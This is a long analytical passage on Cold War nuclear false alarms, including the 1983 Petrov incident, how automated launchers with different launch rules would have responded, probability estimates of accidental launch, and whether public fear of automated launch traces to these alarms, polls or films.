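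The sideways view should have protected the sensor from reflected sunlight. Light that leaves the ground at an angle of 12° passes through almost five times as much air as light going straight up, and the air absorbs some of the infrared. But high clouds are above most of that air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and sent much more light into the sensor. As different clouds began to reflect the sun, the computer reported one launch after another.

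Forden and colleagues call the clouds over Malmstrom a guess. The broader explanation is better supported, because the inquiry's finding about lighting also pointed to sunlight and software. Forden and colleagues describe the reflections as an unexpected effect, but PBS is less certain that they were a complete surprise. Podvig's history gives some reason for doubt, since the designers had several satellites watch the same area partly so that sunlight reflected off clouds would not blind all of them at once. The designers may have foreseen that sunlight could hide a missile but not that it could look like one. It is also unclear whether a second satellite was watching the missile fields at that moment and, if so, why its data did not stop the alarm.

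From 1984 the Soviet Union kept a backup geostationary satellite over the Atlantic, which also viewed the American missile fields sideways, but from another direction. Forden (2008) explains that two very different viewing directions protect against cloud reflections, because the same cloud is unlikely to reflect the sun towards both satellites. Forden and colleagues treat the backup as a sign that the Soviet Union had understood the problem. But the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, so at least part of the plan was older than the alarm. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

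Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. He said that his superiors first promised him a reward, then reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-warning and missile-defence forces, remembered that Petrov's correct actions were duly noted. A semi-official Russian history also mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, according to Podvig's post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). The same history dates the alarm to July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

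### Whether Petrov withheld the warning

Petrov told the South China Morning Post, "I reported the attack was false", and Podvig, drawing on an interview with Petrov by the journalist David Hoffman, gives the same account in a 2025 paper. In many other accounts, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. RFE/RL writes that he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command and didn't. Sweeney also says that he did not notify his superiors, and Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action". Petrov's own statement deserves more weight than summaries by people who were not there.

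Petrov probably could not have kept the alarm secret. Podvig reports that the computer sent the alarm automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently on through every level to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had already suspected this in 2000, because Petrov remembered officers calling him for more information. The accounts in which he withheld the warning may come from a misunderstanding of his refusal to confirm that the attack was real.

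Petrov still needed courage to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, and the crew had just found nothing wrong with the system. He also could not know how his superiors would react, whether he confirmed the alarm or called it false.

### From an alarm to a Soviet launch

Contrary to the popular story, Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have been extremely unlikely to launch missiles even if Petrov had confirmed the attack, because several steps still separated a warning from a launch. The table shows the usual procedure as he describes it and what happened that night.

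| Step | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|
| The computer at Serpukhov-15 reports an attack | It reported five launches |
| The command centre of the early-warning army receives the alarm | It did, automatically, and then received Petrov's assessment |
| The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces receives the alarm | It apparently did, automatically |
| The General Staff's command centre receives the alarm and checks it | The alarm apparently arrived, but there is no evidence that officers were ready to treat it as real |
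| The General Staff consults the political and military leaders | No evidence of this |
| The leaders issue a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to send a launch order | No evidence of this |
| Sensors confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | There were none |
| The leaders decide whether to order a launch | They never had to |

In the late 1960s, Soviet planners considered relying on launch on warning but rejected it. They wanted to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. By 1983 they were moving to a faster procedure that let missiles launch during an attack, but leaders would still wait for the first explosions. Podvig cites a Soviet document estimating that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United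 States. Leaders who expected to have that much left were under less pressure to launch early.

Several earlier errors support Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East ran its live computer in training mode while showing a senior party official how the station worked. He had not told his superiors, and the computer reported a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it only about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, a computer wrongly identified the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the retaliation procedure.

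In the mid-1970s, a technical fault had also sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which is reassuring for a force whose officers expected their equipment to fail. The remaining centre followed the false order.

Blair thought the 1983 alarm was much more dangerous. He described the Soviet system as "on hair-trigger alert" and thought that leaders who heard of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. He considered it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. His main point is about the leaders' state of mind, which the usual procedure doesn't reveal. Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. He wrote flatly in a 2022 post that nobody would have launched without explosions,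 but that was the policy, and frightened leaders might have departed from it. The two earlier computer alarms also came in calmer years.

A false alarm could also have been dangerous without causing an immediate launch. Podvig does not think the threshold for the preliminary command was very high, because the command was not an order to fire. But it would have removed one of the physical barriers to a launch and given at least one backup command post conditional authority to order one. A later error, such as a mistaken report of an explosion, would then have been more dangerous. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that Soviet leaders might decide to strike first because they thought an American attack was coming. Podvig disputes the premise, since he believes the Soviet Union had neither the means nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces.

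In 2006, when Petrov received an award at the United Nations, Russia's mission there said that one person could neither have started nor prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems. The Russian government has an interest in making its weapons look safe, but its claim matches Podvig's independent account.

Podvig's account is more convincing on the available evidence. For the alarm to cause a launch, Petrov would have had to confirm it, three higher command centres would have had to accept it, and the leaders would have had to abandon their usual procedure and fire before any explosion. These steps were not independent, because officers higher up relied on Serpukhov-15's assessment and would have found it harder to reject a confirmed alarm. But radars would have given those officers new evidence about halfway through a missile's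 flight. Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion and lowered a risk that was probably already small. Podvig co-wrote the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous", but by 2025 he considered its danger "somewhat exaggerated".

### How the story became public

The Soviet Union kept the alarm secret. It was described in print by 1993, although many accounts date its disclosure to 1998 and credit Votintsev's memoirs. Podvig's source for the inquiry and its findings is a series of articles that Votintsev published in 1993 in a Russian journal of military history. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, also traces the story in the Western media to 1993.

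Petrov became famous later. He gave a BBC television interview in October 1998, and the *Washington Post* published Hoffman's article about him in February 1999. Sweeney relies on that article, and RFE/RL repeats Petrov's remark about a "funny feeling" in his gut, which gave the article its title. Later accounts that agree with one another may therefore depend on the same few interviews.

The story spread further through awards from 2004 onwards, Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* in 2009 and a film about Petrov in 2014. Respondents to Schwartz and Horowitz's 2023 survey of the British public could have come across it in any of these forms. Anti-nuclear campaigners of the early 1980s could not have known about it, nor could Cold War writers of novels and films about accidental war.

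## What an automated launcher would have done with these alarms

None of these alarms reached a machine that could fire by itself. What such a machine would have done depends on its launch rule, and three simple rules cover most of the designs described so far:

- Under a one-sensor rule, the launcher fires when either satellites or radars report an attack.
- Under a two-sensor rule, it fires only when satellites and radars report the same attack.
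- Under an explosion rule, which resembles Perimeter's, it fires only after sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil and the launcher loses contact with the country's leaders.

The table applies each rule to the main alarms. The last row covers a Norwegian scientific rocket that set off a Russian alarm in 1995 because it looked like it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no other false alarm that led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response.

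| Alarm | One-sensor rule | Two-sensor rule | Explosion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon over Norway, October 1960 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Lost lines to NORAD and Thule, November 1961 | No launch, unless silence counts as a report | No launch | No launch |
| Test tape at Moorestown, October 1962 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Soviet radar in training mode, January 1978 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
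| Falling rocket, October 1979 | Launch | Probably no launch | No launch |
| Test data, November 1979 | Launch only if the data come from NORAD's computers | Unclear if the data come from NORAD's computers; otherwise no launch | No launch |
| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | Probably launch | Unclear | No launch |
| Faulty chip, May and June 1980 | Launch only if the data come from NORAD's messages | Unclear if the data come from NORAD's messages; otherwise no launch | No launch |
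| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch | Probably no launch | No launch |

The one-sensor rule would have caused an accidental launch in six of the ten cases, and probably in a seventh. A designer could reduce that number by making the launcher ignore small attacks. A minimum of 100 missiles would have excluded the single missiles of October 1962 and October 1979, the five of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket. But an enemy who guessed the minimum could destroy the capital with ten missiles and get no response.

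The outcome of the November 1979 and 1980 alarms would have depended on where the launcher got its data. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper from the National Security Archive, the coastal radars connected directly to the command posts reported nothing in June 1980. A launcher that took its data straight from the sensors would not have fired, but one that relied on NORAD's messages would have received a report of 2,020 missiles. The simulated attack of November 1979 might also have satisfied the two-sensor rule, if it included both satellite and radar reports.

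Connecting the launcher directly to the sensors would not prevent every error of this kind. A memo published by the National Security Archive describes a satellite test in which an operator's mistake left a switch wrongly set at a ground station in Australia, so the station sent test data as real data. The test team recognised the error, and the response went no further than a missile display conference.

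### Exceptions to the two-sensor rule

The two-sensor rule would not clearly have led to a launch in any of the ten cases. It gives the least protection when real rockets cause the alarm, because both kinds of sensor can detect them. The Soviet missiles in March 1980 were real, and it is unclear from the accounts whether both kinds of sensor tracked the one whose possible landing area included Alaska.

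The Norwegian rocket shows a different weakness. The Soviet Union built its warning satellites to watch the American missile fields, so they were unlikely to confirm a launch from Norway. They would have been just as unlikely to confirm a real submarine attack from nearby seas, and a launcher that strictly required two sensors to agree would have ignored it. In the supplement to their article, Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which Russian procedures allow a "missile attack" signal based on radar data alone, though they may require stricter criteria for identifying a target and a longer tracking time. An automated launcher with the same exception might have launched missiles in response to the rocket.

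Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence in a crisis already pointed to an attack, a report from one kind of sensor could be enough. NORAD would also have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. An automated launcher that followed these rules could fire in a crisis because a sensor had broken down, even if no sensor had reported a missile.

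### What the alarms say about an explosion trigger

The explosion rule gives "no launch" in every row, but this is weak evidence that a launcher using it would be safe. Nine of the ten alarms came from errors in detecting missiles, and a launcher like Perimeter does not monitor for missiles. The lost lines of 1961 came closest to testing the rule, because SAC lost contact with two sites at once, but no sensor reported an explosion.

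Engineers judging such a launcher would need to know how often its sensors mistake something else for a nuclear explosion and how often contact with the leaders fails at the same time. Barrett's figure of about one asteroid explosion of at least 20 kilotons a year is for the whole planet. The Soviet Union covered about 4.4% of the Earth's surface, so one would have occurred above it roughly every 23 years. An asteroid explosion releases no nuclear radiation, so it should not have produced all the signs that Perimeter's sensors checked for, and communications would also have had to fail.

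But the two conditions are not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from terrorism or an accident, could both trigger the sensors and cut the links to the leaders. The danger also depends heavily on whether someone has switched the system on. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's (2020) summary of Barrett's RAND analysis includes the advice that the United States should do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Dead Hand.

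### How often officers had to assess an alarm

The ten cases are the famous ones, but warning officers dealt with many more detections that never became news. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's yearly counts of warning conferences.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
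|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Duty officers held routine conferences when a sensor detected something harmless, or when a change to a sensor's position or settings might produce odd data. They held other missile display conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. Only a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, and no alarm led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

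Officers considered 999 possible threats in seven years, and six of them, about one in 167, led to a threat assessment conference. The yearly number of possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not mean that the equipment was getting worse.

The zeros after 1980 are just as hard to interpret. By the time Marsh wrote, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's screens showed, so an error like the one in June 1980 might no longer have led to a threat assessment conference. The counts are also a poor measure of computer faults. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these incidents before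 June 1980.

### From alarms to accidental launches

Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to compare launch on warning, which she defined as needing only one kind of sensor, with launch under attack, which needs two. By her count, the six occurred over six years, so a president who fired every time would start a war by mistake after about a year on average. She treated this as the shortest plausible wait, since a president would not fire every time. An automated launcher with a one-sensor rule would fire whenever the data met that rule.

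For launch under attack, she supposed that false alarms on the two kinds of sensor would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. An attack by land-based missiles lasts about 30 minutes, so the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. With one alarm a year, the chance of this is about

27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00005,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The average wait for a mistaken launch is then about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, which leave less time for an overlap, she arrived at 58,400 years.

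The difference between one year and 19,467 years depends on the two kinds of sensor erring independently. They don't when a single cause, such as a real rocket or a faulty shared computer, sets off both. If one alarm in 100 has a shared cause, there is a double alarm about once a century, nearly 200 times as often as Marsh calculated. Making each sensor more reliable does little to reduce that rate, because nearly all the double alarms have a shared cause.

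The effect is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, or *a* = 0.001 times a year, and the launcher never misses one. False alarms that satisfy its rule come *f* times a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is

*a* / (*a* + *f*),

and the chance of at least one accidental launch in forty years is

1 − exp(−40 × *f*),

where exp is the exponential function.

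| Launch rule | False alarms that satisfy it, per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of an accidental launch in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| Two sensors that err independently | 0.00005 | 95% | 0.2% |
| Two sensors, with a shared cause behind one alarm in 100 | 0.01 | 9% | 33% |

With one sensor, 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false because attacks are so rare, even though the launcher detects every attack. If two independent sensors must agree, most alarms are real. But if even a small share of false alarms come from causes that affect both sensors, most of that improvement is lost.

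If both countries had automated launchers, the launchers could also set each other off. Marsh describes a model by Bereanu in which one country's false alarm triggers its launch system, the launch triggers the other country's warning system, and that system triggers a launch in return. She objected that people stood between these steps, which was true of the forces she studied but would not be true of two automated launchers. An article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that even without a launch, an alert on one side can provoke an alert on the other that seems to confirm the original false alarm.

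### Two published estimates

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that if a country relied on launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises.

Marsh describes an earlier, 1984 version of this work by Sennott and Crissey, who counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and simulated how long officers would take to resolve it. They assumed retaliation would follow if an alarm lasted past the point at which missiles had to leave their silos or risk destruction. Marsh objected that NORAD did not consider most of these events false alarms, because officers resolved them by ordinary procedures long before anyone had to decide whether to launch.

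The result of such a model depends heavily on how much time is available to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues took figures from this work for their own model, including a typical average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. Their central values for the time American leaders would have under launch on warning are 20.25 minutes for land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. If the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/3.5), which is 0.3% for 20.25 minutes and 40% for 3.25 minutes. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the month is about 6% if all the alarms concern land-based missiles, but nearly 100% if they all concern submarine missiles. This helps explain why Wallace and colleagues recommended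 dismantling weapons with short flight times.

A president facing an unresolved alarm still has to decide whether to launch. A launcher that fired at the deadline unless someone had cancelled the alarm would turn the 50% chance of an unresolved alarm into a 50% chance of a launch. The estimate is therefore a better guide to the risk from an automated launcher than to the risk from the forces of 1986, provided that the launcher treated routine possible threats as alarms.

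Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken belief that it was under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. Their main assumptions were:

- The American conference counts for 1977–83 applied to both countries and had not changed much by 2012.
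- Leaders required evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis.
- A crisis like that of 1962 occurred most likely once in 50 years and lasted 13 to 30 days.
- Leaders who faced an alarm at the highest level would launch a third of the time in calm periods and half the time in a crisis, on average.

The average estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch was 2% a year, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders never believed an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. Over forty years, a constant 2% yearly chance means a 55% chance of at least one mistaken launch. That forty-year chance is under 1% if the yearly chance is 0.02% and about 95% if it is 7%, so the estimate is very uncertain.

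The assumption about leaders has almost no evidence behind it. If *n* alarms have reached a leader without causing a launch, the method gives an average launch probability of 1/(*n* + 2). This is a third for calm periods, where the Norwegian rocket is the only case, and a half for crises, where there are no cases. If an automated launcher replaced the leaders in this model and always fired, the calm-period risk would triple and the crisis risk would double. Since each supplies about half of the 2%, the total would rise to roughly 5% a year. If Podvig is right that leaders would almost never fire before an explosion, the 2% is far too high, but the 5% would hardly change because it does not depend on the leaders. Automation would then multiply the risk by much more than 2.5.

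The model also treats a threat assessment conference as a sign that a second sensor has confirmed the first. None of the four conferences that Hart and Goldwater describe clearly fits that description. The false attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 did not come from sensors, and a single radar misidentified the falling rocket. If the conferences were less serious than the model's estimate requires, that estimate is probably too high. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including their reliance on thirty-year-old data, and give more weight to the range than to the exact numbers.

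Other estimates are of similar size. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war between the two countries from any cause. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years above 50%, or a little over 1% a year. That figure covers accidents as well as crises and conventional wars that escalate. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and all the estimates rely on much the same few incidents.

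### Luck or safeguards

Scholars disagree about why none of these alarms led to a launch. Sagan stressed that the same errors could have been much worse at another moment, such as during a crisis. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by the British research institute Chatham House on cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, also concludes that the world has been lucky. It argues that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance.

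Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reaches the opposite conclusion. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical, suggesting there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Hart and Goldwater made a narrower version of this argument about the alarms of June 1980.

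The alarms give little support to the claim about disobedience. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 were following procedure when they compared the screens with the sensors, and Petrov reported his alarm. The argument about timing is stronger. An officer who rejects a warning because Khrushchev is in New York, or because no crisis is under way, is relying on a circumstance that nobody planned as a safeguard.

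The false alarms don't make a good case for an automated launcher, whether careful people or luck prevented the launches. Automation would remove those people as a safeguard, and if luck prevented the launches, a machine would need the same luck. The best argument for automation is that much of what the careful people did was simple enough to program. In June 1980, for example, a computer could have taken less than a second to find the inconsistencies that showed the alarm was false. But somebody would have had to think of the checks beforehand, and before June 1980 NORAD had not even given its messages an adequate error check.

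The Norwegian rocket is a difficult case for both sides. Barrett and colleagues place the 1983 alarm roughly at the level of a threat assessment conference that went no further, but they place the rocket at the level of a missile attack conference. By that measure, an alarm about a harmless rocket passed every check below the president, several years after the Cold War had ended. This counts against the idea that the safeguards kept every incident far from a launch. But the Russian leadership then considered the evidence and decided not to fire, as Tertrais would expect, and there is no sign that anyone disobeyed an order. Because so little time is available, an alarm may also reach a president before the officers who pass it on believe it. Even so, an automated launcher would leave out the final human decision.

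### Records from surviving worlds

The record is also weak evidence of how likely a mistaken launch was, since people can study it only because no false alarm led to a catastrophe. Suppose a country's leaders receive ten serious false alarms and have a one-in-two chance of believing each one and launching. Only about one such history in 1,000 avoids a mistaken launch. If the chance is instead one in 1,000 for each alarm, about 99% of histories avoid a mistaken launch. In either case, surviving historians would find the same record of ten false alarms and ten correct decisions.

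People disagree about what to conclude from this. On the usual approach, survival is still evidence of safety because people survive much more often in safe histories. Someone who first thought the two kinds of leader equally likely would end up giving the reckless kind a probability of about 0.1%. Others reply that nobody could have observed the alternative, so survival should leave the probability at 50%. This reply works only if the war would have left nobody to study it. Historians could still study the alarms after a mistaken launch of a few missiles, or even after a large war that some countries survived.

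Survivorship bias is also more likely to remove mistaken launches than near misses from the record we can study. If ten alarms reached leaders on average and the leaders believed half of them, the histories without a launch would still contain about five rejected alarms. The public record contains one, the Norwegian rocket, which suggests that few alarms reached leaders, unless governments have kept others secret. Bennett, discussing case studies as a way to assess nuclear risk, warns that any list of close calls will be incomplete and biased because some data are classified, so a better list could establish only a lower bound on the risk.

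## Whether public fear of accidental launch comes from the false-alarm record

The British experiments showed that the public expected more mistaken launches from a computer than from Putin, but not why. Schwartz and Horowitz mention Petrov only when they review the arguments of experts who distrust automation. They base their prediction about the public instead on the novelty of the technology, recent software errors and frightening films, and they did not test which of these mattered. Any of them could explain the 13-point effect, and so could public memory of the Cold War false alarms.

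The false alarms could have influenced people directly, through news reports, books and documentaries, or indirectly, if writers of films and novels borrowed from them. Someone who has never heard of Petrov or the 46-cent chip might still have learned from fiction that a warning computer can report an attack that isn't happening.

The Petrov story is often told in a simplified form. Even Schwartz and Horowitz write that Petrov decided not to report the warning, which contradicts his own account. People who know only that version have more reason to think that a computer in his place would have started a war.

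### Cold War polls about accidents

If the false alarms created the fear, it should have been weaker before people heard about them. Testing this would require a question about accidental launch that pollsters asked in the same words for decades. The surviving polls provide only fragments of such a record, and nearly all are American.

*Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collects 79 polls on defences against nuclear attack. In one, from June 1964, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked Americans how desirable it would be to put "anti-missile missiles" around cities. Interviewers then named possible drawbacks one at a time, including "some risk that these missiles could be fired by accident". People answered on a scale from +3 (very desirable) to −3 (extremely undesirable).

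| What the question mentioned | Very desirable (+3) | Undesirable (−1 to −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles around all larger cities, no drawback | 61% | 9% |
| Missiles around the respondent's own or nearest city, no drawback | 46% | 12% |
| Slightly lower property values | 39% | 9% |
| Poorer television reception | 42% | 9% |
| Shelters for everyone | 40% | 10% |
| Some local opposition | 40% | 8% |
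| Loss of a lot of land | 40% | 9% |
| Some risk of firing by accident | 29% | 22% |

The gap between the 61% and the 29% can't be attributed to the risk of an accident alone, because every drawback reduced enthusiasm, and so did moving the missiles closer to home. The other drawbacks are a better comparison. Compared with them, the risk of an accident cut strong support by about 11 points more and more than doubled the share who found the missiles undesirable. The answers to the questions about drawbacks add up to only 86–88%, probably because interviewers did not ask them of people who had already rejected the missiles. Opposition to accident-prone missiles may therefore have been higher than 22%.

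The survey shows that people cared about accidents 15 years before the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but not that they expected accidents to happen, because the interviewer raised the risk and respondents only had to say how much it bothered them. The missiles were also defensive, and when NORC asked people who had brought up such missiles how they worked, only 5% mentioned a nuclear warhead. Many respondents may therefore have been picturing a stray rocket rather than a nuclear explosion.

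A later survey that Graham also reproduces, conducted in July 1972 and May 1974, asked about missiles that could destroy enemy rockets in flight. It asked the minority who felt sure that these missiles would have bad results to name the most important results themselves. Only 10% of this group in 1972 and 11% in 1974 mentioned error or something going wrong. About twice as many mentioned the arms race, and nearly as many said that the missiles could lead to war. Those who mentioned error were at most a few percent of everyone who considered the question.

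The contrast with 1964 suggests that many people disliked the risk of an accident when an interviewer raised it but seldom thought of it themselves. The two surveys differ in too many ways to show how large this effect was. Schwartz and Horowitz also raised the possibility of a mistake in the British experiments, so their respondents may have formed a view on the spot, from whatever they knew about computers and Putin, without having worried about an accidental launch before.

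### Crises and the general fear of nuclear war

Pollsters asked much more often whether nuclear war was likely at all. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans' beliefs had changed remarkably little since 1945. The average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. In local surveys, people on average put the chance of one within their lifetimes at a third in Pittsburgh and a half in Chicago. The main change was that people had become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. About 40% rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did in the early 1980s.

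If publicity about the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had convinced millions of people that a computer might start a war, general expectations of nuclear war should have risen too. Fiske's finding counts against a large and lasting effect. A smaller one could easily go unnoticed, since fear of accidents might have risen while fear of deliberate attack fell, leaving the total unchanged.

The polls also suggest that people thought a nuclear war could begin with the escalation of a conventional one. According to a 1983 review by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn, which Fiske cites, between 63% and 79% of Americans since 1946 had believed that any major war would become nuclear. They could therefore expect a nuclear war without believing that a faulty computer would start it.

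Changes in public concern fit this picture. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller 1979) tracked concern about war from the 1940s. Concern rose with political and military events: the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, the events in Hungary and Suez in 1956, the Soviet shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and the Berlin crisis of 1961. It could also fade quickly once a crisis ended. Tom W. Smith, who studied American opinion about the Cuban missile crisis, reports that concern about Cuba fell from 31% after the settlement to 3% by September 1963.

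The crises show that public fear can rise without any technical failure, but they don't show that people would have ignored a false alarm they knew about. People could not react to alarms they had not heard of, and the false attack report of 28 October 1962 stayed almost unknown for three decades. Mueller's study also came out in the same year that a false attack warning generated by a computer first made national headlines.

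### Films, headlines and the order of events

Writers often credit three films with teaching people to fear an accidental nuclear war. In *Fail-Safe*, a technical fault sends American bombers to destroy Moscow. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general orders an attack, and a Soviet "Doomsday Machine" responds automatically. In *WarGames*, a computer with access to the American arsenal mistakes a simulated war for a real one. The table lists the films alongside the alarms and the polls that might have shown their influence.

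| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1962 | The novel *Fail-Safe* appears |
| January 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove* reaches cinemas |
| June 1964 | NORC asks about missiles that might fire by accident |
| October 1964 | The film of *Fail-Safe* reaches cinemas |
| 1972 and 1974 | About one in ten of those who see drawbacks to missile defence mention error |
| November 1979 and June 1980 | Newspapers report NORAD's false alarms |
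| Late 1981 | 63% of Americans see a real chance of nuclear war somewhere within five years |
| June 1983 | *WarGames* reaches cinemas |
| January 1985 | A poll finds growing concern about nuclear war |
| 1998–99 | Petrov becomes widely known |

Petrov's story became public too late to explain anyone's fear of accidental war during the Cold War. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 cannot explain the answers of 1964, and neither can the film of *Fail-Safe*, although the novel might have contributed. People also feared war at the push of a button before *Dr. Strangelove*. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes Americans' relief in July 1963, when the test-ban treaty seemed to end a decade of nuclear fear, and lists "push-button war" among their earlier fears. That phrase covers deliberate as well as accidental war, but it shows that people already associated nuclear weapons with speed and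 machinery.

Dates are much less useful for showing which earlier event caused a later fear. The 63% comes from a poll that TIME magazine published nearly a year after Ronald Reagan became president, about 18 months after the second round of NORAD alarms. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations between the superpowers had collapsed, and either could account for the figure even if the false alarms had no effect. The question did not ask how the war would start. It also concerned war anywhere in the world, so the result cannot be compared directly with the surveys in which Americans thought nuclear war unlikely.

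The same problem applies to *WarGames*. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reports growing concern in January 1985, a year and a half after the film. But Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes two other media events from the autumn of 1983. Carl Sagan's article on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, ran in a popular Sunday newspaper supplement, and *The Day After*, a television film, depicted a nuclear attack on Kansas. Both concerned the consequences of a war rather than a computer's mistake. They may also have affected opinion in other ways. Yankelovich and Doble (1984), in *Public mood*, found that Americans had come to believe a nuclear war could be neither won nor survived, and people can become more afraid of nuclear war because it looks deadlier without thinking an accident any more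 likely.

Of the three films Schwartz and Horowitz give as examples, only *WarGames* is about a machine that might launch in response to an attack that is not taking place. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a human orders the unauthorised launch that starts the disaster, and the Doomsday Machine works as its designers intended, because a real American bomb has fallen on the Soviet Union. In *The Terminator*, a computer attacks humanity on purpose so that nobody can switch it off.

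*WarGames* also resembles the alarm of November 1979, since both involve a simulated attack appearing on NORAD's live screens. Whether or not the writers had that alarm in mind, viewers learned of a real danger, and for some the film may have been their only exposure to anything like the 1979 alarm. If a survey found that *WarGames* fans were more afraid of automated launch, researchers therefore could not treat the film and the false alarms as unrelated causes.

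There is some direct evidence that films matter. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Young and Carpenter (2018), who surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had watched more of the frightening films about armed artificial intelligence were more opposed to such weapons. Among the heaviest viewers of science fiction, a reminder of popular culture before the questions strengthened this link. The reminder's effect is more informative because Young and Carpenter could assign the reminder at random. They could not assign years of film-watching, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about untrustworthy ones. Opposition to these weapons also does not show that people expect them to fire by mistake, since some may object on moral grounds.

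### What people know about past false alarms

The false alarms can directly influence only people who have heard of them, and surveys of other nuclear facts suggest that this group may not be large. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, drew on more than 500 American surveys and concluded that the public's awareness of nuclear issues was extremely high but its detailed knowledge extremely low. In an August 1982 poll from his earlier collection, 66% of Americans did not know that their country could not stop incoming missiles. In 1985, only about a third had heard of the treaty limiting missile defences, 13 years after Nixon signed it.

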